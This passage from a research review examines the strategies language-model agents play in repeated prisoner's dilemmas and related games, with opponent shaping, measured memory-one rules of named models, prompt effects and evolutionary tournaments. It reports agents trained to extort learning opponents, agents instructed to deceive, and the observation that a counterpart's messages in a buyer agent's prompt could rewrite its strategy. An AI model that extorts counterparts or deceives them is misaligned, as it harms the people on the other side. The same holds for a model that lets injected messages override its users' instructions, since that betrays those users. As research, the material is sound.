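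Next, the team trained a new agent against the frozen one. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by exploiting its tendency to adapt, pushing it into cooperating on unequal terms. The extortioner averaged about 0.9 when trained with a method that plans ahead using a learned model of the game, and about 1.25 with A2C, a more standard method. Mutual cooperation gives each player only 1, so the victim in the second case averaged at most 0.5. TFT would have held any opponent to 1.01, which the opponent can reach by defecting only in the last round.

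When Weis and colleagues trained two extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative. During a match, each agent's attempts to extort the other led the other to cooperate, and training then reinforced that cooperation. With A2C, though, some pairs later returned to mutual defection.

Finally, the team trained agents from scratch, with half their matches against another learner and half against random memory-one strategies. Both training methods led the learners to cooperate with each other. When the team told the learners who their opponent was, or removed the memory-one strategies, they ended up defecting against each other. Partway through the successful training, the agents mostly defected against memory-one opponents that did not behave like TFT. A cooperative fixed rule that meets such agents therefore has to retaliate early enough for them to detect it.

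### Shaping an opponent that is still learning

Over many matches, an agent can steer an opponent that keeps updating its weights. *Opponent shaping* means choosing moves for their effect on what the other side learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) traces the idea to LOLA, a 2018 method that includes the opponent's next learning step in the agent's own update. Two LOLA learners trained together learned to play tit-for-tat (TFT). Two later methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, treated the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game.

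Their own method, ShapeLLM, applies this approach to language models. The agents were copies of Google's Gemma 2, in the version with about two billion parameters. They played 20-round episodes with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. An ordinary learner saw the previous round and updated its weights after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of outcomes across five episodes and updated only after all five, so it could learn how its behaviour in one episode affected the opponent in the next.

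| Pair, tested after training | First agent averages | Second agent averages |
|---|---|---|
| two ordinary learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| shaper and ordinary learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |

The shaper earned almost the maximum of 4, while its victim earned far less than the 1 it could have guaranteed by defecting. Even the harshest of Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies earns less than 3.67 at these payoffs, because it cannot push its opponent below 1. The shaper started out cooperative, cut its cooperation sharply, held it for a while at a level that kept the victim cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing.

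The result held for victims that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. An ordinary learner given a count of outcomes within each episode did not become a shaper, and both players still averaged 1. Garcia Segura and colleagues also used shaping to produce cooperation. When they raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, the two agents cooperated and the ordinary learner averaged 2.86. They tested only one small model, which chose each move by producing a single word or letter, so the results may not carry over to larger models that reason and negotiate.

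A shaper cannot gain in this way from TFT, because TFT never updates. In a 20-round match at these payoffs, an opponent does best against TFT by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. The opponent then averages 3.05 and TFT averages 2.85. In this game, TFT protects its user much better than the learning did.

Training can also produce a fixed strategy that resists exploitation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that several open language models became greedy when each was trained to maximise its own reward in three social dilemmas. Agents trained this way could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that cooperated too much when it used little reasoning.

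The team then used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. It encourages an agent to make moves that help the opponent if the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages those moves if the agent has done worse. This resembles reciprocity. The team froze an agent trained with this method and trained a selfish agent against it. The selfish agent could not exploit the frozen agent and learned to cooperate.

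### Learning rules that weigh fairness

If the buyer and seller both learn, the result depends on what each is trying to improve. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, studied learners that repeatedly try small changes to a memory-one strategy. A *selfish* learner keeps a change if it raises its own payoff. In a donation game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs, and most runs ended in mutual defection.

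When the players' payoffs are similar, the alternative rule mostly keeps changes that raise their total. When the payoffs are far apart, it gives more weight to changes that narrow the gap. Most pairs ended up cooperating if at least one of the two learners used this rule.

When both players defect in the simulations, their payoffs are equal, so the fairness-minded learner tries to raise the total payoff and begins to cooperate occasionally. If the selfish player takes advantage, the payoff gap grows and the learner starts to make its cooperation conditional. Once the selfish player earns more by cooperating than by defecting, its own learning rule leads it to cooperate. The learner needs both goals, fairness and a high total payoff. A learner that pursued only the total payoff tended to become an unconditional cooperator and was exploited, while one that pursued only fairness ended up with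 equal but low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two learning rules compete under the replicator dynamics. Selfish learning won if players judged a rule after fewer than about 20 learning steps. With somewhat more steps, either rule could persist if it was common enough. When players waited about 60 steps, the fairness-minded rule took over even from a starting share of 0.1%. Selfish learning survived in some other games, mainly those in which two selfish learners already reached efficient outcomes. Data agents might have trouble using the fairness-minded rule because it requires knowing the other side's payoffs.

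Concern for fairness can also make a player harder to extort. Evidence for this comes from a re-analysis of an experiment in which people unknowingly played against computer programs. Full cooperation maximised their earnings against both a strongly generous and a strongly extortionate program. At first, people cooperated about 31% of the time with either program. By the end, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% of the time with the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer.

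The Bayesian Reciprocator, introduced by Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, does not care about every opponent equally. It adds the other player's payoff to its own, weighted by its belief B that the other player follows the same principle:

value of an action = own payoff + B × the other's payoff.

A Reciprocator that can give up 1 so that the other player gets 3 does so when B, the probability it assigns to the other player also being a Reciprocator, exceeds one third. It starts at B = 1/2, so it begins by cooperating, and then updates B by Bayes' rule, allowing for mistakes. Suppose the only other possibilities are a selfish player and an unconditional altruist, each with an initial probability of 1/4, and 2.5% of actions go wrong. One unprovoked refusal then lowers B to about 4.8%, and the Reciprocator stops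 cooperating. A refusal that follows the Reciprocator's own refusal lowers B much less, because another Reciprocator might have done the same.

In simulated populations of ten, the Reciprocator competed with ALLD, ALLC, TFT, GTFT, WSLS, Forgiver and extortionate strategies. It was the most common strategy in almost all conditions tested, whether players moved simultaneously or in turn. However, ALLD won when matches were very short, mistakes were very frequent or cooperation brought little benefit. The same program works when payoffs and available actions change in every round, which TFT cannot handle.

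The theorems on displacement still apply to the Reciprocator, because its beliefs depend on the history of play in a fixed way, which makes it a fixed strategy too. It was also slow to distinguish other Reciprocators from unconditional altruists, since both cooperate with it. And its list of possible opponents contained the types that were in the tournament, so the results are little evidence of how it would do against an unfamiliar strategy designed to mislead it.

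### Seeing the other player's move first

In practice, one player sometimes sees the other's move before choosing its own. Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games*, gave each player the same probability of seeing the other's current move. At a probability of 0, the players move simultaneously. At 0.5, one of them always moves second, but neither knows in advance which.

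A memory-one strategy for this game needs twelve probabilities instead of four. There are four possible outcomes of the previous round, and in the current round the player may see cooperation, see defection or see nothing. The team simulated a billion generations in each of 80 runs, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a small rate of mistakes. These were the average population shares:

| Chance of seeing the other's move | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
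|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 62.9% | 80.3% | 12.6% | 3.8% |
| More generous variants of WSLS | 0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 6.0% |
| GTFT | 36.5% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Leader-Follower | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 17.8% |
| Rare, short-lived strategies | 0.5% | 12.9% | 59.8% | 66.7% |

The WSLS in the table can sometimes defect after mutual defection, so it avoids the weakness ordinary WSLS has at these payoffs. It did well when players seldom saw each other's moves, but cooperation became much rarer once the chance of seeing a move reached 0.4. A player that sees the other cooperate can defect and be sure of earning 5 that round. For example, a variant of WSLS that defects whenever it sees the other's move earns more than WSLS whenever that chance is above zero, although it does poorly against other strategies.

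When two Leader-Followers meet, the first to move defects, and the other sees this and cooperates. They average 2.5 each if they lead equally often, which is less than the 3 for mutual cooperation but more than most alternatives earned at high visibility. When Unakafov and colleagues raised R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, above 3.2, cooperative strategies prevailed at every level of visibility, though less completely when visibility was high. The model gives both players an equal chance of seeing the other's move, which suits agents that act at about the same time but not a data market in which the buyer always inspects the file before paying.

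### Programs that rivals can read

An opponent's code reveals more than its current move does, because the code also specifies replies the opponent has never had to use. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that receives the other program's text as input. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player could gain by replacing its own while the others keep theirs.

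Suppose a program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies earn 3 each, while any other program earns at most 1 against it, even in a single round. The program is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) at any continuation probability δ. The theorems that rule out an ESS in the ordinary repeated game do not apply, because players here can read each other's programs as well as see each other's moves. ALLC is no longer a neutral mutant, because the program defects against it. Like agents that recognise their own brand, the program can also invade a population of ALLD players from any starting share.

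However, two programs that differed by a single comment would defect against each other forever, even if both developers were honest. A more useful program would have to judge what unfamiliar code will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this ability by showing language models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when class names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models would probably do better. But the correct answer is "yes" for both TFT and ALLC, so the test does not measure whether a model can tell which programs would retaliate.

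They also had agents run by Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, write programs to play each other. In each of ten stages, both agents submitted a program for a ten-round match. After the first stage they could also read the opponent's previous program and see the results before writing a new one. The experimenters gave the agents one of three objectives:

- *cooperative* agents were to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting the opponent;
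- *deceptive* agents were to maximise it using deception where that helped;
- *plain* agents were simply to maximise it.

The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. Cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount of payoff to the other two types, and they often wrote defences into their programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. The programs inspected the opponent's code much less after the first stage, because the agents were already adjusting their programs between stages.

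Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator dynamics. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the starting mixture determined which type prevailed. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, plain maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture.

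These results come from one model given three sets of instructions, and the agents could rewrite their programs after every match. A fourth type of agent might still be able to enter a cooperative population that is stable against the other two types, as ALLC can enter a population of TFT and GRIM.

Open code also protects the buyer only if the seller runs the program it disclosed. The seller could assure the buyer of this by using a short published program to make its decisions and letting the buyer, or someone both sides trust, check that this program is running. If a language model chooses each move itself, there is no such program to disclose, and the buyer has to infer the seller's strategy from its behaviour.

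## The strategies that language models play

A language model that chooses each move itself also follows a fixed strategy, provided that nobody changes its weights or instructions during the match. Each possible history of play determines the probability that the model will cooperate next. Nobody wrote this rule down, so the developer has to measure these probabilities.

Early work was mostly observational. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play short repeated games against one another, human-like strategies and people. The models did well in games of the prisoner's dilemma type and worse in games that require coordination. After the other player defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again unless the prompt warned that the other player might make mistakes. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategies of cooperation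 and defection in five large language models* that this behaviour is much like GRIM.

A match in which both players always cooperate does not show how either would respond to a defection, so Pal and colleagues asked the models directly.

### Five models and five rules

In their prompt, the team described the game without naming it. They called the options L and R, said the interaction lasted "several rounds", and gave the payoffs as 5, 3, 1 and 0. They then stated what both players had done in the previous round and asked for a single letter, with no explanation. They asked each model 50 times about the first round and 50 times about each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The shares of cooperative answers in these five situations give a memory-one strategy, written here as (p₀; p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD).

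The last two columns are for δ = 0.99, at which a match lasts 100 rounds on average. The final column gives the share of a million random memory-one opponents that would earn more against the rule than a copy of the rule would.

| Model | Measured rule | Closest known strategy | ALLD averages against it | Random opponents that do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | (1; 1, 0, 1, 1) | Forgiver | 3.01 | 2.01% |
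| Gemini 2.5 Pro | (0.82; 1, 0, 0.02, 0.42) | WSLS | 2.20 | under 0.01% |
| GPT-4o | (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) | GRIM | 1.04 | none |
| GPT-5 | (1; 1, 0, 0.54, 1) | between WSLS and Forgiver | 3.01 | 0.82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | (1; 1, 0.26, 0.98, 0.56) | GTFT | 2.74 | none |

All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and only Llama ever cooperated right after the other player had exploited it. The models differed mainly in what they did after exploiting the other player and after mutual defection.

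Claude's rule, Forgiver, is the "firm but fair" strategy from the game in which players take turns. It defects only after a round in which it cooperated and its opponent defected. When players move simultaneously, it differs from TFT only in cooperating after mutual defection. Two Forgivers can therefore escape from mutual defection, but after a single mistake they alternate in retaliating, as two TFT players do, until another mistake interrupts them. If mistakes are rare and equally likely in both directions, two Forgivers average 2.75 points per round, compared with 2.25 for two TFT players. GPT-5's rule recovers much faster because, after exploiting the other player, it defects again about half the time, which leads to mutual defection and then straight back to cooperation.

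### One point in a hundred rounds

In an endless match, all five rules are partners by Pal and colleagues' definition, and therefore Nash equilibrium strategies. At δ = 0.99, only GPT-4o's and Llama's rules remain Nash equilibrium strategies.

Such a small change in δ matters because two of the rules were exactly on the boundary. When ALLD plays Forgiver, Forgiver cooperates in every second round, so ALLD earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. In an endless match this averages exactly 3, the payoff for cooperating. If the match can end, each 5 is slightly more likely to be played than the 1 that follows it, and ALLD averages

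(5 + δ)/(1 + δ),

which is above 3 at any δ below 1. GPT-5's rule responds to ALLD in the same way.

At δ = 0.99 the opponent gains only about 1 point per match, scoring 301 instead of 300, but Forgiver's total falls from 300 to about 50. The Nash test measures only the opponent's gain, so it leaves out most of the damage. Even in an endless match, an opponent could reduce Forgiver's average to 0.5 without lowering its own. For that reason, the stricter definition of a partner by Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund excludes Forgiver at these payoffs.

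Gemini's rule fails the test less severely. It defects in the first round 18% of the time, and two copies then take a while to start cooperating, so they average only 2.96. Claude's rule recovers from a bad start sooner and averages 2.98 against Gemini's rule.

The small percentages in the table offer little reassurance to a developer who expects a deliberate attack. An opponent that has measured the rule can calculate the best reply instead of picking a strategy at random, and the best reply to Forgiver is ALLD.

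Fifty answers also leave some doubt about the rules that passed. Llama cooperated 26% of the time after being exploited and 56% of the time after mutual defection, but the upper ends of the statistical intervals are 40% and 69%. If both true rates were that high, ALLD would average about 3.1 against Llama in a long match, and Llama's rule would fail too.

### When the game changes

Pal and colleagues next told the models the probability that the match would end after each round. Shorter matches make exploitation more tempting, so a sensible player should become less forgiving. The following table gives the share of random opponents that do better against each model's new rule than its own copy does:

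| δ in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | under 0.01% | none | 1.5% | none |
| 0.9 | 22% | 0.05% | none | 13% | none |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.04% | none | 34% | none |
| 0.5 | 100% | 5% | 54% | 74% | none |

Claude used Forgiver every time, even when a match lasted only two rounds on average. Llama switched to GRIM as soon as the prompt mentioned any chance of stopping, and kept to it. Gemini and GPT-5 adapted in the expected direction as δ, the probability of another round, changed. After exploiting the other player, for example, GPT-5 cooperated 86% of the time at δ = 0.99 and 18% at δ = 0.5. Neither model's rule was a Nash equilibrium strategy at any of these values.

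Claude also kept Forgiver when the payoffs changed. In these tests, mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points, and switching from cooperating to defecting gained a player x points whatever the other did. With these payoffs, Forgiver, like WSLS, is safe in long matches only if a player gives up less by cooperating than half of what the other player gains. At δ = 0.99 it passed for x up to 4. At x = 6, about a third of random opponents did better against it than a copy of Forgiver did, and at x = 9 about 90% did. GPT-4o's rule moved from WSLS towards GRIM as x increased, which kept it a Nash equilibrium strategy at almost every x.

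The models generally played differently when there would be no further rounds. When the prompt described a single round with no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 always defected, Gemini cooperated in 8 of 50 trials, and Llama always cooperated. The benchmark *CoopEval* also finds that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas.

In matches with a known length of ten rounds, every model except GPT-5 cooperated throughout, even though defecting in the last round earns more whatever the other player does. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and then defected.

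A model's strategy can also depend on how much history the prompt includes. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were still partners in a practically endless match, but Llama became too forgiving. It usually retaliated only after being exploited twice in a row, much like tit for two tats. Given the frequencies measured for Llama, an opponent that defects every other round would average about 3.7 against it. *The Memory Curse* (2026) examines much longer histories and argues that they can erode models' intention to cooperate. An agent tested with a short history and deployed with a long one may therefore play a different strategy from the one its developer tested.

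### Winning a tournament of five

Pal and colleagues also ran the inferred rules against one another in 15 tournaments, one for each neutral version of the prompt. Claude's rule won 12 of them when each rule also played its own copy and 11 when those matches were left out, and it never finished below third.

This does not show that Forgiver is stable, because the field contained few rules that would exploit it. In the tournament based on the original prompt, almost every pair cooperated throughout. GPT-5 scored 14.9793 and Claude 14.9792, where each score is the sum of the average payoffs from five matches. Nearly all the differences came from Gemini's occasional opening defections.

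Adding one ALLD player to that tournament changes the order. GPT-4o's rule, which had come fourth, moves into first place because ALLD can exploit GRIM only once:

| | Original score | Score with ALLD added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.85 | 15.84 |
| Llama 3.3 | 14.97 | 15.53 |
| GPT-5 | 14.98 | 15.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.98 | 15.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.55 | 15.25 |
| ALLD | – | 13.00 |

ALLD comes last, but it would still take over a large all-Forgiver population completely at δ = 0.99. A rare ALLD player averages 3.01 and the Forgivers average 3. ALLD's advantage grows as it spreads, because ALLD players earn 1 against each other and Forgivers earn only 0.5 against them. Rankings therefore don't show whether a strategy can resist invasion. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* has the same limitation when it reports that language models performed about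 as well as the best of 240 classical strategies in a tournament.

### Recognising a rule from play

A counterpart usually has to work out an agent's rule from its actual moves, because it cannot question the agent 50 times about hypothetical rounds. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. They generated matches played by ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS, some with 5% of moves changed at random, and trained several classifiers to identify the strategy. The best classifier, a neural network that processes the moves in order, was right about 94% of the time on the noisy matches.

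They then applied the classifier to ten-round matches between language models and kept only classifications made with more than 90% confidence. WSLS was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels were mostly ALLC (31.7%) and WSLS (29.6%), while Mistral Large's were spread fairly evenly over all four strategies.

These shares are hard to interpret because ALLC, TFT and WSLS make the same moves when nobody defects. The team therefore also gave each match every label that fitted its moves. A model labelled ALLC might still have punished a defection, so the label alone does not show that the model is exploitable. The classifier also had no label for GRIM or Forgiver, the rules that Pal and colleagues found for GPT-4o and a later Claude model.

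The study also reports that the language of the prompt affected the strategies, but it describes the effect inconsistently. The main text associates English with WSLS, whereas the appendix reports the most unconditional defection in English. Either way, a strategy measured in one language may not hold in another.

### Newer models

All the models described so far are older than those in use in December 2026, and newer models may play differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models played each other and fixed strategies such as TFT, GRIM and ALLD. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%.

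It also changed a lot between versions. It fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's smaller models, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models.

The last round shows a similar contrast. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine but never in round ten, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated to the end in Pal and colleagues' matches. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different opponents, but an opponent that expected Gemini 3 Pro to behave like Gemini 2.5 Pro could have lost the last round to it.

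*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether models adapt at all, using a six-player game instead of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player starts with 40 units and, in each of ten rounds, puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120, all players lose their remaining units with probability p. A group does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half, and exactly 120 in total, or 20 per player, when p is above one half.

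The team tested five models over 3,950 games: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When each model played with its own copies, every one except Grok paid close to 20 units at every risk above zero. Extreme caution might explain those payments, but it cannot explain why four of the five models also paid when there was no risk. Grok paid 37 units, Claude 21, Gemini 20 and Qwen 18, while GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing.

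The models also played 1,000 games, each with five scripted partners. They played optimally in only 186, and in all 186 the optimal total was the usual 20 units. They did respond to their partners. For the four models other than Grok, the partners' behaviour explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what they paid. The level of risk and its interaction with the partners' behaviour explained at most 5%.

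When asked in separate calls which plan earned more, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly answered correctly and changed their answer when the risk changed. In the game, however, they paid almost the same amount at low and high risk. A developer therefore cannot test an agent's strategy by asking it to explain the game.

These results support treating a model under a given prompt as a fixed rule that reacts to the other players but often not to the stakes. They do not show which rule current models would use in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Finding out would require asking each new model Pal and colleagues' 250 questions.

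### When the user writes the rule

A user can change the rule much more easily than a new release can. Pal and colleagues added a single sentence to their original prompt and measured the rules again:

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | near ALLD | near ALLD |
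| "Maximize your own number of points." | ALLD | near ALLD | near ALLD | near WSLS | GRIM |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | ALLC | near Forgiver | ALLC | near Forgiver | near Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | ALLC | ALLC | ALLC | ALLC | near Forgiver |

With the first sentence, all five models defected throughout, except that GPT-5 and Llama occasionally cooperated in the opening round. A data buyer is more likely to write something like the second, which can lower the buyer's own score. Against the five models' original rules at δ = 0.99, ALLD would total 12.0 points over the five matches, while Claude's original rule totals 15.0, so Claude would have earned its user more points without the instruction to maximise them.

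The third sentence sounds prudent, but it stopped Claude and GPT-4o from retaliating at all, so any opponent could exploit them. This problem is harder to detect because all five models cooperated when given that sentence, and every pair's scores averaged 3. Testing an agent only against other cooperative agents would miss it.

Personality descriptions can have a similar effect. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* finds that agreeableness influenced cooperation more than any other trait. Earlier models became more cooperative but easier to exploit when given explicit personality information, while later models cooperated more selectively, particularly with exploitative opponents.

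Proving that a rule is safe therefore proves little about the product if users can rewrite its prompt. As a precaution, the developer can measure the rule again under the instructions that users actually give. Collecting 50 answers in each of five situations takes only 250 short calls per prompt. If the rule is memory-one, the developer can then use the two test opponents that Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund identified to check whether it lets anyone profit from defecting. If the agent sees the whole history, its rule may not be memory-one, and the developer would have to test it in full matches against a wider range of opponents.

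A more reliable precaution is to let ordinary code decide whether to cooperate. The language model could read the files and messages and report whether the seller delivered sound data, and a few lines of code would apply the rule to that report. Users could still set prices and quantities, but a sentence in the prompt about maximising points would no longer turn a reciprocator into a defector. The report would still be vulnerable to the prompt, since an instruction to be tough on suppliers might lead the model to classify good files as junk. The rule would treat such errors as defections by the seller, so it would need to tolerate some apparent defections.

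The seller can't be sure of the buyer's rule either, because even if it recognises the buyer's model, it doesn't know what the user has told that model. The players in Pal and colleagues' matches exchanged no messages, but in a real market the seller's messages would also enter the buyer's prompt, and a sentence from the seller might change the buyer's rule as easily as one from the user. The seller could not change the rule this way if it ran in separate code.

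## What happens when AI agents' strategies compete for adoption

Even a rule that runs in separate code, where prompts can't affect it, can lose users. If data buyers compare results and switch to whichever agent earned most, a rule's share of the market depends on which other agents are on sale. Since 2025, several researchers have tested strategies that language models play or write under this kind of selection. Their results vary widely, mainly because the experiments differ in who plays whom, what successful players pass on and whether new strategies can enter.

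### Language models among classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six of them started with 24 players: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google Gemini model and ten classic strategies. The classic strategies included TFT, GRIM, WSLS, GTFT, suspicious tit for tat (STFT) and a Bayesian program that estimates which of four simple strategies it faces and plays the best reply. They did not include ALLD or ALLC. The language models chose one move at a time and were given the match history and the probability that the match would end.

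Each tournament had five phases, and in each phase every player played every other player. Between phases, the program divided each strategy's average score by the average over all strategies, squared the result and multiplied the strategy's number of copies by that square. It then rounded the counts to whole players and adjusted them to bring the total back to 24. No new strategy could enter, although in one run the program kept putting a random player back in.

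The next table shows the runs with the more advanced pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini:

| δ | Gemini cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates | Gemini copies at the end | GPT-4o mini copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

At δ = 0.25, a match lasts only one and a third rounds on average. Retaliation can't make cooperation worthwhile in such short matches, since even GRIM needs a δ of at least 1/2. Gemini switched to defecting almost always. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and was gone by the third phase. In one written explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end, but cooperated anyway to build trust.

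Payne and Alloui-Cros rightly treat this as a failure to adapt. But hand-written reciprocators disappeared too, TFT and GTFT in the same phase as GPT-4o mini, and GRIM and WSLS one phase later. The only other survivor was STFT, which also opens with a defection. GPT-4o mini's mistake was to open with cooperation, since no rule that does so can last in this setting.

At δ = 0.75, the number of copies of each strategy did not change over five phases, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as a balance between cooperative and exploitative strategies. Rounding could also explain this, because a strategy with two copies kept two unless it scored at least about 12% above the average or 13% below it.

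The seventh tournament started with four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and the random player. All three language models cooperated more than 92% of the time. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Claude resumed cooperation after 63% of the times an opponent exploited it and GPT-4o mini after only 47%, so being too forgiving doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini finished behind Claude. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so a difference of a copy or two may be luck.

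### Strategies that models write in advance

A developer can also have a model write the whole strategy before the match and then inspect it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language, which GPT-4o then turned into Python code. They did this with three kinds of prompt: a plain one that described the game, a rewriting one that also had the model criticise and revise its strategy, and a story one that described a situation such as a trade negotiation without game theory terms.

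They then created a population of 12 players, each with an attitude rather than a strategy. Before every 1,000-round match, each player randomly drew one of the 25 strategies for its attitude. After everyone had played everyone else, one step of a Moran process copied one player's attitude to another. They repeated this until only one attitude was left, and an attitude that had died out could not return.

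Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude would win as often as its starting share. The next table compares that figure with how often the aggressive attitude actually won, from the lowest to the highest result across models and prompts:

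| Starting population | By chance alone | Two older models | Four newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| four of each attitude | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| the same, with 10% of moves going wrong | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| eight aggressive, two of each other attitude | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| the same, with 10% of moves going wrong | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

In balanced populations without errors, the aggressive attitude always won less often than expected by chance. With the newer models, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude won most often in the other two. The two outcomes differ little, because neutral strategies mostly behave like cooperative ones. Willis and colleagues found that both tend to open with cooperation and then follow something close to tit-for-tat.

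Aggression did best among the older models when GPT-4o used the plain prompt. Its aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 against one another, while its cooperative strategies averaged 1.55 against them, so a few cooperators could not have invaded a population of aggressors. Based on the payoffs that Willis and colleagues report, cooperators would average 2.47 and aggressors 2.08 with four players of each attitude. In the unequal starting population, which had eight aggressors, all three attitudes would average about 1.94, so none had more than a little advantage. Aggression won 66% of those runs, about what chance would produce.

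Errors helped the aggressors in most cases. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is because an opponent can't be sure a defection was deliberate. Another, simpler reason is that errors bring the payoffs closer together, so the outcome depends more on chance. With GPT-4o's rewriting prompt, errors roughly halved the cooperators' advantage. When the aggressors started in the majority, their win rate rose from 49% to 63%, close to the 67% expected by chance.

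The highest figure, 77%, is harder to attribute to chance. It comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash with the story prompt, and the same model reached 73% with the rewriting prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar counts these as the only two results above 67%. The published results include a third, 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that three-point gap could be sampling error. In the other nine combinations, aggressors that started with two-thirds of the population won at most about two-thirds of the time, even with errors.

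Asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to criticise and rewrite its strategies made the aggressive ones more competitive. With the plain prompt, they earned 61% as much as its cooperative strategies. After the rewrite they earned 91% as much, largely because they cooperated more. From a majority start without errors, aggression won 59% of runs after the rewrite, compared with 12% under the plain prompt.

Each population contained strategies from a single model, so the experiments show whether Gemini's aggressive strategies displace Gemini's cooperative ones, but not whether either would displace Claude's. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves populations that mix models as an open question.

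Selection also acted only on attitudes, each a fixed mixture of 25 strategies from which a player draws before every match. If one of the 25 cooperative strategies never retaliates, cooperative players use it in 4% of their matches for as long as the attitude survives. Its share can't grow by chance, as ALLC's does when it undermines TFT, so the experiments leave out the main danger that the theory identifies.

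### When many agents share one game

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, did mix models from different companies, and selfishness mostly won. In their simulation, 512 users each choose Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and give it either a selfish or a collective instruction. Each model had written 512 strategies in advance for each instruction and each of three games:

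- In the *public goods* game, players decide whether to contribute to a pot that doubles and then pays everyone equally.
- In the *collective risk* game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
- In the *common pool* game, players harvest a resource that stops regrowing if they take too much.

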